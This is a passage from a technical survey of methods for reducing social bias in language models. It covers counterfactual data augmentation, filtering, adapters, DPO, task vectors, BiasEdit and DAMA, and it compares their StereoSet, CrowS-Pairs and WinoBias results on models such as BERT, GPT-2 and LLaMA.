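| FairSteer | 110 prompt pairs and a large labelled set for the detector | One detector score and at most one addition | Length of the vector; the 0.5 threshold decides when it applies |
| FAST | A list of stereotypes with counterfactuals, and training | A small network with 1.3–1.5% as many parameters as the model | $a$ and $b$ during training |

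The extra computation is small in every case. Even INLP's matrix for BERT has only about 590,000 entries, compared with 109.5 million weights in the model. If the next step is a matrix multiplication, the user can multiply the two matrices together once and avoid the extra computation, but this changes the model's weights. FAST's module is non-linear, so it has to stay separate. Its strength is also fixed once training ends, whereas a user of ordinary steering can change $\alpha$ from one question to the next.

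## Rebalancing the data and retraining the weights

Projection and steering leave a trained model's weights unchanged, whereas further training can change what the model has learned. The result depends on the training text, the objective and which parameters the training updates. If the model becomes less useful after retraining, any of these could be the cause.

### Swapping the words

For two groups, CDA needs only a list of word pairs. Xie and Lukasiewicz used 56 pairs for gender, which turn "The chairman thanked his wife" into "The chairwoman thanked her husband". This swap is good because both sentences are natural, and including both in the training data presents men and women in the role equally often.

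With three groups, the program that makes the swaps also has to decide which group replaces which. Suppose it chose a replacement for each word separately in "The rabbi and the imam met at the synagogue". It could produce "The priest and the priest met at the mosque". Two people of different religions have become two Christians, and the Jewish words have turned Christian in one place and Muslim in another. Xie and Lukasiewicz prevent both errors by swapping whole groups:

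1. Find the groups that the text mentions, and skip the text if it mentions none.
2. List every way of giving each of these groups a new identity, with no two groups receiving the same one. Leave out the assignment that changes nothing.
3. Draw a fixed number of these assignments at random (two, for race and religion).
4. Make one copy of the text for each assignment, replacing all the listed words accordingly, and add the copies and the original to the training corpus.

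If the list covers $N$ groups and the text mentions $n$ of them, the number of possible assignments is

$$\frac{N!}{(N-n)!} - 1$$

The rabbi sentence mentions two of the three religious groups, so swapping groups can produce five other versions. One version replaces the Jewish words with Christian ones and the Muslim words with Jewish ones, which gives "The priest and the rabbi met at the church".

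Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) summarise variations on this procedure in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. Some researchers train only on the swapped copies. Others swap words in the original text with a certain probability, so the corpus doesn't grow.

### Swaps that go wrong

The program swaps words without regard to meaning. It changes "King Henry divorced his wife" to "Queen Henry divorced her husband" because "king" is on the gender list and "Henry" is not. The race list groups "black" with "caucasian" and "asian", so "a black dress" may become "a caucasian dress". "Her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", so a program that ignores grammar can turn "I told her" into "I told his".

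Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect that ambiguous words are part of the reason CDA worked less well for race and religion than for gender. The word lists for race and religion were also much shorter, with six triples each.

A swap can also weaken an association that the model should keep. *FineDeb* (Saravanan, Mullick and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The ___ man went to the mosque", where "Muslim" ought to be more probable than "Christian". A consistent swap preserves this association because it changes the mosque to a church along with the man's religion. But "Ramadan" is not on Xie and Lukasiewicz's list, so a sentence about a Muslim man fasting during Ramadan would produce copies in which the man is Christian or Jewish. The model would then learn that all three are equally likely.

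### Adding context to the swapped sentences

Parihar and colleagues argue that mechanical swaps harm a model because the new sentences differ too much from its pretraining text. Their method, Context-CDA, starts with an ordinary gender swap in a collection of news commentary. Llama 3 8B Instruct then rephrases each swapped sentence with more context, and a filter removes the sentences the smaller target model is most uncertain about.

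The filter measures uncertainty by semantic entropy. For each sentence, it uses several rephrased versions, groups together those that imply each other, and adds up the probabilities within each group. With $M$ versions, and $c_j$ for the meaning of version $j$, the semantic entropy is approximately

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p(c_j \mid x)$$

If ten versions all have the same meaning, the result is 0, however different their wording. If nine share one meaning, with a total probability of 0.9, and the tenth has another, with a probability of 0.1, the result is about 0.33. Two equally probable meanings give 0.69. The method drops the 30% of sentences with the highest values.

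A sentence can be clear but false, so this filter might well keep "Queen Henry divorced her husband". Llama may correct such a sentence when it rephrases it, but it may also add new stereotypes. For example, if it is asked for more context about a female doctor, it could make her a paediatrician who is good with children. Parihar and colleagues suggest adding fact-checking and human review later.

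They report these scores for gender:

| Model and training | StereoSet stereotype score | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | Language modelling score | icat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unmodified | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 | 63.96 |
| BERT, CDA | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 | 56.71 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 | 66.48 |
| GPT-2, unmodified | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 | 57.04 |
| GPT-2, CDA | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 | 59.39 |
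| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 | 66.01 |

Context-CDA improves on ordinary CDA mostly by preserving more of the model's language modelling ability. CDA lowered BERT's language modelling score by 11.5 points and Context-CDA lowered it by 1.2, while the two methods' stereotype scores differ by at most 1.5 points. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-2 did slightly better with ordinary CDA, though the difference is far smaller than the benchmark's margin of error.

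Ordinary CDA may look worse here than it needs to. In Xie and Lukasiewicz's experiments, full fine-tuning on swapped Wikipedia text left BERT's language modelling score almost unchanged. They trained for two passes through the data, while Parihar and colleagues trained for dozens. Context-CDA began to beat CDA on BERT's bias scores only after about 75 passes. Training that long on a narrow corpus encourages overfitting, in which the model learns the quirks of its training text and gets worse at handling other text. Richer sentences would reduce overfitting even if they taught the model nothing more about gender.

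Context-CDA also had only a modest effect on bias in applications. When models were trained further on tasks such as classifying biographies by profession, it did about as well as CDA on most measures of bias, and better on one of the three measures for BERT.

### Filtering

Filtering removes text from the training data, whereas CDA adds it. A developer can remove documents that contain certain words, or have a classifier score every document and drop those above a threshold. These techniques apply to both a pretraining corpus and the much smaller fine-tuning dataset.

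Filtering works best against explicit statements, such as a post that calls all members of a group criminals. It is much less effective against associations that come from frequency. Suppose a corpus has four sentences about male engineers for every one about a female engineer. If all five are true and inoffensive, a filter will keep them, and the model will still learn that engineers are usually men. CDA would equalize the number of sentences about male and female engineers.

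Filters also remove harmless text. Suppose that 1% of a million documents stereotype some group, and that a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 9,000 stereotyped documents and 49,500 harmless ones. The harmless documents are unlikely to be a random sample, because an article about discrimination resembles a stereotyped document more than a recipe does. A model trained on the remaining text may learn less about the groups that the developer wanted to protect, and may become worse at recognising discriminatory language, an ability that Self-Debias depends on.

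To measure how much a pretraining filter lowers stereotype scores, a researcher would have to pretrain the same model twice, once on the full data and once on the filtered data, and compare both bias and general ability. Experiments with CDA, adapters and editing can't replace that comparison, because they all start from a model that is already pretrained.

There is slightly more evidence on fine-tuning data. Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022), in *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, cite earlier work in which training GPT-3 on a curated dataset reduced its biased output. Parihar and colleagues compared three settings of their filter. They settled on dropping 30% of the sentences, because dropping 20% sometimes left more bias and dropping 40% seemed to discard useful examples. They concede that BERT's StereoSet results call for a finer comparison. They don't report results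 without filtering, so it is unclear how much of Context-CDA's benefit comes from the filter and how much from the rewriting. They also chose the threshold using the same benchmarks they report results on.

### How retraining damages a model

Full fine-tuning can overwrite any weight, and Gira and colleagues count catastrophic forgetting among its main drawbacks. How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training text. Xie and Lukasiewicz fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on three corpora, all with swapped gender words, and measured its perplexity on WikiText-2. Perplexity was 29.7 before fine-tuning. It rose to 80.5 in the model trained on single sentences from Wikipedia, 56.5 in the model trained on Wikipedia passages of 1,024 tokens, and 38.3 in the model trained on passages of the same length from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's original training data.

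The swapping procedure was the same each time, so most of the damage in the worst case came from the choice of text. Training on isolated sentences probably made GPT-2 worse at using a long context. Unfamiliar subject matter can't be the reason, since the test passages also come from Wikipedia. The damage barely showed on StereoSet, where the language modelling score fell only from 91.01 to 90.23 even in the worst case.

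Training on short sentences seems to reduce bias more than training on long passages. With an adapter, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from the unmodified model's 56.87 to 51.15 after training on short sentences, but rose to 59.92 after training on long Wikipedia passages. Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that this is because the training objective averages over all the tokens in an example, so a single swapped pronoun counts for less in a longer one. These figures come from one run per corpus, and other runs could differ by a few points.

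The objective can do damage of its own. FineDeb, by Saravanan and colleagues, trains BERT on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are BERT's representations of the two sentences, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ those of the two group words, the loss is the mean squared error between

$$S_1 - S_2 \quad \text{and} \quad W_1 - W_2$$

The aim is for swapping the group word to change the sentence's representation only by the difference between the two words. A second phase freezes these representations and trains BERT's output layer on news articles to restore the model's language ability.

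FineDeb brought the stereotype scores for race and religion within a point of 50, and the score for gender to 53.27. But the language modelling score fell from 84.2 to between 74.1 and 77.7. Saravanan and colleagues also tested BERT with the news training alone, which scored between 83.1 and 85.0, so the loss comes from the debiasing phase. They think this phase may distort the representations.

One response is to update fewer weights. Gira and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 3,680 sentences and changed only the 0.66% of its parameters that rescale the hidden states or encode word positions. This version did slightly better on StereoSet overall than one in which they updated every parameter. Updating the word embeddings as well raised the gender stereotype score to 64.71, above the unmodified model's 62.67. These results show that changing a small part of the model can alter the score. Gira and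 colleagues infer that the prejudice StereoSet measures resides in a small part of the model, but such a change might also alter the score if the prejudice were spread over all the weights.

### Adapters and how to combine them

An adapter can make the same correction as a projection, and it can also make more complex ones. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package of fairness methods, writes the adapter's output as $U\,g(D\,h) + r$, where $D$ compresses the hidden state $h$, $g$ is a non-linear function, $U$ expands the result, and $r$ is the state added to that result. In the two-dimensional example of projection, the direction between the groups was $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let $r = h$, $D = v^\top$ and $U = -v$, so that $D$ compresses the state to one number, and let $g$ keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. For the state (4, 5), $Dh = 6.4$, so the adapter adds $-6.4v$ and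 leaves (0.16, −0.12), the same result as projection. But a state with a negative component along $v$ is unchanged. With the 16 units per layer that Xie and Lukasiewicz used, training can produce a correction that acts in some contexts and not in others.

In *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021) introduced this approach as ADELE. They froze BERT and trained adapters on text rebalanced by CDA. When they added another adapter for a particular task, the model remained fair even after extensive training on that task. They also used multilingual BERT to transfer the correction to six other languages.

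In ADELE, the task adapter sits on top of the debiasing adapter and learns from its output, so the two are not independent. The method in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, called DAM, puts them side by side. Alongside the adapters for the protected attributes, it trains one for the task, then freezes them all and trains a fusion module to combine their outputs:

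$$o = a_t v_t + \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i v_{b_i}$$

The vector $v_t$ comes from the task adapter, and each $v_{b_i}$ comes from the adapter for one attribute. The fusion module computes new weights $a$ for each input, and these weights sum to 1.

DAM trains its debiasing adapters without CDA. A classifier learns to predict an attribute, such as the author's gender, from the model's final state. Training reverses the classifier's gradient before passing it to the adapter, so the adapter learns to make that attribute harder to predict.

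The researchers trained new classifiers to recover the attributes. One dataset of tweets had two gender labels and five age groups, so guessing would give balanced accuracies of 50% and 20%. When BERT was fully fine-tuned against both attributes at once, the classifiers still reached 52.0% for gender and 27.4% for age. With DAM they reached 51.6% and 22.0%. A single adapter trained against both attributes hid them about as well, with 52.9% and 21.8%, but its accuracy on the main task was 89.9%, compared with 92.4% for DAM. Keeping the adapters separate therefore helped the main task more than it helped hide the attributes, and it required 24.8 million trainable parameters instead of 4.4 million.

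These tests measure whether a classifier can detect gender or age, not whether the model prefers stereotypes. *MAFIA* (2024) comes closer to ADELE's original purpose because it uses the same kind of fusion for adapters trained with CDA, one for each type of bias.

Switching an adapter on or off gives only two settings. *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters* replaces the addition with a gate, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a factor between 0 and 1. A small network computes a value $x$ for each number, and the factor is

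$$g = 1 - \frac{\log_2(\omega + 1)}{1 + e^{x}}$$

The user sets $\omega$ between 0 and 1 after training. At $\omega = 0$, every factor is 1, which restores the original model. If $x = 0$, the factor is about 0.71 at $\omega = 0.5$, which would shrink a hidden value of 2 to about 1.42, and 0.5 at $\omega = 1$, which would shrink it to 1. The gate is never trained at intermediate settings, but the researchers found that information about the attribute declined continuously as they raised $\omega$. Being able to adjust $\omega$ would be useful for a search engine that should ignore gender in a query about becoming a CEO but use it in one about early symptoms of pregnancy.

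An active adapter can still weaken the model's abilities. Xie and Lukasiewicz tested BERT on four sets of facts. On three of them, the version with an adapter had the right answer among its top ten less often than the fully fine-tuned version did.

### Training targets for larger models

Researchers can also apply CDA to a large chat model, but they more often train on questions and answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give a desired answer to each example question. If the desired answer is nearly always that the text doesn't contain the information, the model may learn to give that answer regardless of the question. The training set therefore also needs questions whose answers are in the text.

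Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of answers. For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_0$ those of a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training holds the model to the copy. If the preferred answer becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the bracket equals $\ln 4$, or 1.39.

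The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer falls to half its original probability and the rejected one to a tenth, the bracket is $\ln 5$, or 1.61, and the loss is lower than before. The probability that both have lost goes to other answers, which may be worse. If the preferred answer is the anti-stereotype, the DPO loss also keeps falling after the two answers become equally probable, and the model can end up with the opposite bias.

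A task vector works on the weights directly. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on stereotyped text, takes the difference between its weights and the original ones, and subtracts a multiple of that difference from the original model:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{biased}} - \theta_0)$$

If training a copy of the model on stereotypes raised a weight from 2.0 to 2.3, then $\lambda = 0.5$ would lower the original model's weight to 1.85. This resembles subtracting the anti-expert from a model's logits, as Tong and colleagues did, but it adds no computation when the model runs. Subtracting the weight change also removes some of what else the copy learned from that text, such as an informal style.

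Unlearning trains the model to make stereotyped text less probable. Its simplest form reverses ordinary training and minimises $\log p(\text{stereotyped text})$. This quantity has no lower limit, so training never converges and can damage the model's grasp of the grammar and vocabulary that stereotyped sentences share with other text. Practical versions therefore add a term that penalises changes on unrelated text. How well this protects the model depends on how much of its knowledge that text covers.

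### BiasEdit: learning how to change the weights

Model editing is meant to change one association and leave the rest alone. Xu and colleagues trained BiasEdit's editor networks, which start from a pair of sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". The program calculates the gradient of a debiasing loss, which indicates how each weight in a chosen layer affects the gap between the sentences. The editor network converts this gradient into a change to the weights, which the program adds to the model.

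The editors learn from two losses. The debiasing loss compares the edited model's probabilities for the stereotyped sentence, $P_s$, and the anti-stereotyped one, $P_a$:

$$L_d = \text{KL}(P_s \,\|\, P_a) + \text{KL}(P_a \,\|\, P_s)$$

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It depends on which of them comes first, so the loss includes both orders. Unlike the DPO loss, it reaches its minimum when the two are equal. The retention loss compares the model before and after the edit on the meaningless version of the sentence, the one with "fish":

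$$L_r = \text{KL}(P_{\text{before}} \,\|\, P_{\text{after}})$$

The total is $L_d + \lambda L_r$, and Xu and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 5. They edited only one to three of the upper blocks of each model. A separate analysis of GPT-2 had linked bias most strongly to the lower blocks, but editing those harmed language ability more, probably because every later block depends on their output. Training the gender editors for Mistral 7B took about five hours on one graphics card.

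These are the results on StereoSet for gender, race and religion:

| Model | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Change in language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 65.6 / 61.6 / 62.6 | 49.4 / 56.3 / 53.6 | −8.8 / −5.1 / −1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 / 64.2 / 62.4 | 48.6 / 55.9 / 47.4 | −4.8 / −4.4 / −5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 / 65.0 / 56.1 | 46.2 / 51.5 / 50.4 | −8.8 / −8.6 / 0.0 |
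| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 / 65.0 / 60.9 | 49.2 / 53.5 / 51.1 | −13.4 / −11.8 / −10.0 |

The stereotype scores are much closer to 50 than those of the projection methods in the same study. However, Xu and colleagues' claim of "little to no impact" on language ability does not fit the last column. Llama 3 ranked the unrelated word above a meaningful one in about 4% of the gender comparisons before editing and in nearly 18% afterward. General abilities declined less. Llama 3 lost 4.8 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and at most 1.9 on two other tests, while the other models changed little.

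The retention loss may explain part of the damage. As Xu and colleagues describe it, it keeps the probability of the meaningless sentence constant, but neither loss prevents the meaningful sentences from becoming less probable together. Suppose that "soft" has a probability of 0.04, "determined" 0.01 and "fish" 0.002 (invented numbers). An edit that lowers both meaningful words to 0.001 and leaves "fish" unchanged satisfies both losses, but makes "fish" the most probable of the three. The retention loss is still essential. Without it, GPT-2 Medium's gender stereotype score was a good 52.6, but its language modelling score fell 52 points to about 41, below the 50 expected from random choices.

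How BiasEdit was tested matters even more for interpreting the stereotype scores. Xu and colleagues kept the words in the training and test sets separate, but during testing the editors receive the test sentences in batches and generate a new edit for each batch. The reported score is the average across the resulting models. It shows that the editors can correct stereotypes they are given, which is easier than producing one model that handles stereotypes nobody has pointed out. The other methods in the comparison could not use the test sentences this way.

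On a version of the test that replaced the original words with synonyms, editing brought Llama 3's scores closer to 50 for all three kinds of bias, but it moved Mistral's gender score from 48.2 to 58.2 and its religion score from 53.5 to 58.2. Before editing, GPT-2 Medium's gender score was 65.6 with the original words and 52.5 with synonyms, so much of the preference that BiasEdit removes may depend on particular words.

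### DAMA: a projection inside the weights

*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) presents DAMA, which edits a model's weights without training an editor. DAMA looks for directions that link professions with "he", "she" or "they" and uses a projection to remove them from the output of a layer's feed-forward part. The researchers multiply this projection into that part's output matrix, so the model needs no more computation to run. In LLaMA 7B, they edited nine of the 32 layers and removed 256 directions from each.

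They estimated how strongly the model's preference for "he" over "she" depends on a profession's stereotypical gender, as with "lifeguard", and on its definitional gender, as with "businesswoman". The edit reduced the coefficient for stereotypical gender from 0.235 to −0.005, which is almost zero. But it also reduced the coefficient for definitional gender from 0.320 to 0.038, so the model lost most of the information that a businesswoman is a woman. The two kinds of gender information evidently share many directions, and projecting these out of the weights has the same side effect as projecting them out of the hidden states.

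DAMA harmed general language ability less than fine-tuning on a narrow objective. DAMA raised perplexity from 26.1 to 28.9, whereas fine-tuning the same model with LoRA to predict a randomly chosen pronoun after each profession raised it to 51.1. The advantage was less clear for the largest model, LLaMA 65B. Its stereotype coefficient fell only from 0.249 to 0.185, while its accuracy on easy science questions dropped from 73.9% to 67.7%.

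## Comparisons on BERT and GPT-2

In 2021, Meade and colleagues ran the same tests on five debiasing methods, and in 2023 Xie and Lukasiewicz added adapters, prefixes and trainable prompts. These two studies still shape how researchers compare debiasing methods. Their results are dated, because both used models from 2018 and 2019 with at most about 125 million parameters, and even small open models now have billions. But the methods are still in use. In 2025, Xu and colleagues used CDA, SentenceDebias, INLP and Self-Debias as the baselines for BiasEdit.

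### Five methods on four models

Meade and colleagues compared those four methods and a fifth, Dropout, on BERT, its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, and GPT-2. Dropout trains the model further on Wikipedia text with no words swapped, while randomly switching off more of the model's internal values than usual. This may stop the model from learning unwanted associations.

They concluded that Self-Debias was the strongest method and that the methods worked less consistently beyond gender. Their full results cover two benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for each of the four models, which gives eight comparisons for each kind of bias. This is how often each method moved the stereotype score closer to 50:

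| Method | Gender | Race | Religion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debias | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 22 of 24 |
| CDA | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 18 of 24 |
| Dropout | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 18 of 24 |
| INLP | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 15 of 24 |
| SentenceDebias | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 15 of 24 |

Self-Debias was the most reliable method and failed only on ALBERT's two gender scores. The weak results on biases other than gender, however, come almost entirely from the two projection methods. This count also treats tiny changes the same as large ones, and many were tiny. For example, Self-Debias lowered BERT's gender score on StereoSet by only 0.94 points.

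The third benchmark, SEAT, measures associations in a model's hidden states, much as WEAT does for word embeddings. Self-Debias was not tested on it because the method does not change hidden states. On the gender tests, BERT's average association was 0.620. INLP reduced it to 0.204 and SentenceDebias to 0.434, while CDA raised it to 0.722 and Dropout to 0.765. On GPT-2, SEAT showed no significant gender bias before debiasing, and the other four methods all made the score worse. Meade and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt SEAT, since the other two benchmarks do show gender bias in GPT-2.

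Better bias scores often came with worse language modelling. In the clearest case, CDA improved ALBERT's gender score on StereoSet from 59.93 to 55.85 but lowered its language modelling score from 89.77 to 77.11, so its combined icat score fell from 71.9 to 68.1. SentenceDebias gave GPT-2 its best gender score on StereoSet, 56.05, but more than doubled its perplexity, from 30.2 to 65.5. Self-Debias worsened GPT-2's language modelling score and perplexity by less than 2 points each.

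The damage mostly disappeared once the researchers fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. BERT's average was 77.7 before debiasing and between 76.3 and 77.8 after it. With INLP, BERT's average fell by a point, but the whole drop came from one task, and scores on the other eight rose slightly overall. The exception was ALBERT with Dropout, which lost 5.7 points and most of its ability to recognise grammatical sentences. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever a task requires. If so, GLUE is a poor test of how debiasing affects models that are not fine-tuned afterwards.

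### Adapters against post-hoc corrections

Xie and Lukasiewicz compared their CDA-trained models with two post-hoc methods, SentenceDebias and Self-Debias, which they ran using Meade and colleagues' code and default settings. The stereotype scores for these two methods are therefore identical in both studies and do not count as a replication.

These are the gender results, with averages over five runs for the trained methods:

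| Method | BERT: CrowS-Pairs / StereoSet / perplexity | GPT-2: CrowS-Pairs / StereoSet / perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 57.25 / 60.28 / 5.17 | 56.87 / 62.65 / 29.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.11 / 56.43 / 5.52 | 55.88 / 61.88 / 81.8 |
| Prefix | 53.59 / 57.82 / 4.43 | 54.73 / 61.35 / 31.4 |
| Prompt | 57.56 / 58.07 / 4.64 | 54.12 / 61.30 / 30.6 |
| Adapter | 51.68 / 56.04 / 4.93 | 52.29 / 60.33 / 35.3 |
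| SentenceDebias | 52.29 / 59.37 / 5.18 | 56.11 / 56.05 / 56.9 |
| Self-Debias | 52.29 / 59.34 / 7.07 | 56.11 / 60.84 / 31.5 |

Adapters did best among the trained methods on both models and both benchmarks. On BERT, they led the post-hoc corrections by only 0.6 points on CrowS-Pairs, or fewer than two of the 262 sentence pairs, but by more than 3 points on StereoSet. On GPT-2, adapters beat the post-hoc corrections on CrowS-Pairs, but SentenceDebias did best on StereoSet.

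Xie and Lukasiewicz discount SentenceDebias's bias score on GPT-2 because the method nearly doubled the model's perplexity. SentenceDebias would have ranked above the adapter on the icat score, which works out at 76.9 for SentenceDebias and 72.1 for the adapter, because it lost only a little on StereoSet's easy language test.

The trained methods did better than Self-Debias on BERT's perplexity. Self-Debias raised it from 5.17 to 7.07, while the adapter lowered it to 4.93 and the prefix lowered it further. But the test text, WikiText-2, comes from Wikipedia, as did the training text. Meade and colleagues had already suggested that additional training on Wikipedia explained the same improvement in their CDA and Dropout models. To separate the effect of the word swaps from that of the additional training, the researchers would have needed an adapter trained on the same text without swaps.

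GPT-2's perplexity of 81.8 after full fine-tuning, the worst figure in the table, is also weaker evidence against full fine-tuning than it seems. Meade and colleagues applied CDA to all of GPT-2's weights too, and perplexity rose only from 30.2 to 35.3. In Xie and Lukasiewicz's own experiments on race, full fine-tuning raised it from 32.7 to 41.8, using a learning rate one-tenth as large, so each update changed the weights less. Their tests with OpenWebText showed that the choice of training text also matters.

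### Race and religion

For race and religion, the order reversed. The small adapters that had worked for gender no longer reduced bias, so Xie and Lukasiewicz tried larger ones. In three of the four cases they settled on a bottleneck of 384 numbers instead of 16, which comes to about 7.1 million parameters, or 6.5% of BERT. The adapters still lost to Self-Debias on every score (CrowS-Pairs first, then StereoSet):

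| Model and bias | Unmodified | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | SentenceDebias | Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, race | 62.33 / 57.03 | 57.65 / 57.67 | 57.20 / 59.10 | 62.72 / 57.78 | 56.70 / 54.30 |
| BERT, religion | 62.86 / 59.70 | 65.33 / 60.76 | 68.00 / 58.93 | 63.81 / 58.73 | 56.19 / 57.26 |
| GPT-2, race | 59.69 / 58.90 | 60.04 / 56.68 | 61.28 / 57.77 | 55.43 / 56.43 | 53.29 / 57.33 |
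| GPT-2, religion | 62.86 / 63.26 | 54.86 / 64.36 | 62.10 / 62.05 | 35.24 / 59.62 | 58.10 / 60.45 |

Self-Debias beat the adapter in all eight comparisons, though two of the margins were half a point or less. It also raised GPT-2's perplexity less, from 32.7 to about 35 for both kinds of bias, compared with 35.8 and 39.7 for the adapters. On BERT, it still raised perplexity by about a quarter.

The most striking failure was a trainable prompt that raised BERT's religion score on CrowS-Pairs from 62.86 to 83.05, which means BERT rated the stereotypical sentence as more likely in about 87 of the 105 pairs instead of 66. The score varied by less than 2 points between the five runs, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The StereoSet score hardly changed, and perplexity improved from 6.17 to 5.48. Xie and Lukasiewicz chose their training settings by how well the model predicted rebalanced text,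 which they considered a reasonable proxy for low bias, but it was a very poor proxy in this case.

The scoring rule may have contributed, since it compares only the words that differ, such as "Muslim" and "Christian", and the stereotyped sentence is usually about the disadvantaged group. If Wikipedia mentions Christians most often, swapping makes "Muslim" and "Jewish" more common in the training text. A model that then gave these words a higher probability everywhere would score as more biased, even if it had learned nothing new about Muslims or Jews. This can't be the whole explanation, because Meade and colleagues' CDA version of BERT scored as less biased, at 60.00.

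SentenceDebias overshot on religion in three of the four models. It lowered GPT-2's score to 35.24, ALBERT's from 60.00 to 25.71, and RoBERTa's to 40.95, which suggests that removing the religion direction systematically causes overshoot. On StereoSet, however, all three debiased models still favored the stereotype, so the two benchmarks indicate opposite directions of bias.

### Are the word lists to blame?

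Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute CDA's weakness on race and religion to the short, ambiguous word lists, a problem Self-Debias avoids because it uses no list. Their explanation is plausible, and other results allow a partial test of it.

SentenceDebias uses the same lists to find its bias direction. It beat every CDA-trained version of GPT-2 on race in both benchmarks, so the lists contain at least some usable information about race. But it made both of BERT's race scores worse, which fits the explanation better than the GPT-2 result does.

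Dropout raises a different doubt, since it uses no list at all. In Meade and colleagues' experiments it brought BERT's religion score on CrowS-Pairs to 55.24, closer to 50 than CDA's 60.00, and GPT-2's to 52.38, about the same as CDA's 51.43. Some of what looks like the effect of swapping religious words may therefore come from further training on Wikipedia. (The GPT-2 figures need caution. Its three CDA versions, for gender, race and religion, have the same language modelling score to two decimals, which suggests either a shared model or a copying error.)

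Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs*. They kept Xie and Lukasiewicz's code and adapters but replaced the swapped Wikipedia text with 500 sentences that ChatGPT wrote to counter stereotypes, such as "Many students find the Quran to be enlightening." On GPT-2, the CrowS-Pairs score for race was 55.04, compared with 61.28 for the Wikipedia adapter, and the score for religion was 57.78, compared with 62.10. Training was also about 60 times faster because there were so few sentences.

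BERT's results were mixed. Its religion score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 68.00 with the Wikipedia adapter to between 59 and 63 with ChatGPT's text, depending on the prompt. Its race score was 2 to 5 points higher than with Wikipedia text, and its language modelling score about 2 to 3 points lower. Han and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's style differs too much from BERT's training text. When they showed ChatGPT which sentences BERT found easy or hard to predict, the sentences it generated did somewhat less damage.

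These results support the view that the training text was a large part of the problem, but they don't show that the lists were to blame, because the new method differs in other ways. Its sentences contradict stereotypes, whereas CDA only balances the groups, and its training concentrated on the words that carry the stereotype. Training on such sentences can also overcorrect, as when GPT-2's race score on StereoSet dropped to 47.35, slightly past neutral. A cleaner experiment would cut the gender list from 56 pairs to six and repeat the original training. If gender debiasing then became as weak as race debiasing, the length of the list would be a good explanation.

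Replacing the list with a learned rewriter doesn't always reduce bias beyond gender either. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) used one to rebalance the pretraining text for a version of RoBERTa. On CrowS-Pairs, the new model scored closer to 50 than the original for gender, but not for age. The context-aware swaps by Parihar and colleagues cover only gender, so they provide no evidence about other biases.

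### Facts, pronouns and computing cost

Xie and Lukasiewicz also checked whether training against gender bias had damaged the models' factual knowledge. On the four LAMA datasets, they report losses of 0 to 6.8 points in top-ten accuracy for the parameter-efficient methods and conclude that the models largely kept their knowledge.

That is a generous reading of BERT's results. On the Google-RE dataset, the adapter lowered BERT's share of correct answers from 28.7% to 22.0%, a loss of nearly a quarter. Full fine-tuning did slightly worse, at 21.4%. On T-REx, the adapter lowered the share by 5.2 points and full fine-tuning by 3.2. GPT-2 mostly improved, and the adapter raised its share on Google-RE from 10.9% to 14.1%. Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute the gains to facts in Wikipedia, so the test mixes any damage from debiasing with what the models learned from the text. All the figures come from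 single runs, and the test did not include SentenceDebias or Self-Debias.

Their last test used WinoBias, which has sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The model has to work out whom the pronoun refers to, and a biased model does better when the answer matches a stereotype. On the hard examples, which give no grammatical clue, the results were as follows (the gap is the score on stereotypical examples minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones):

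| Training method | BERT: average F1 / gap | GPT-2: average F1 / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 69.5 / 2.9 | 63.4 / −0.1 |
| Adapter | 66.3 / 0.5 | 60.3 / 0.7 |
| Prefix | 64.8 / 0.5 | 52.2 / −1.1 |
| Prompt | 55.0 / 3.2 | 52.9 / 1.1 |

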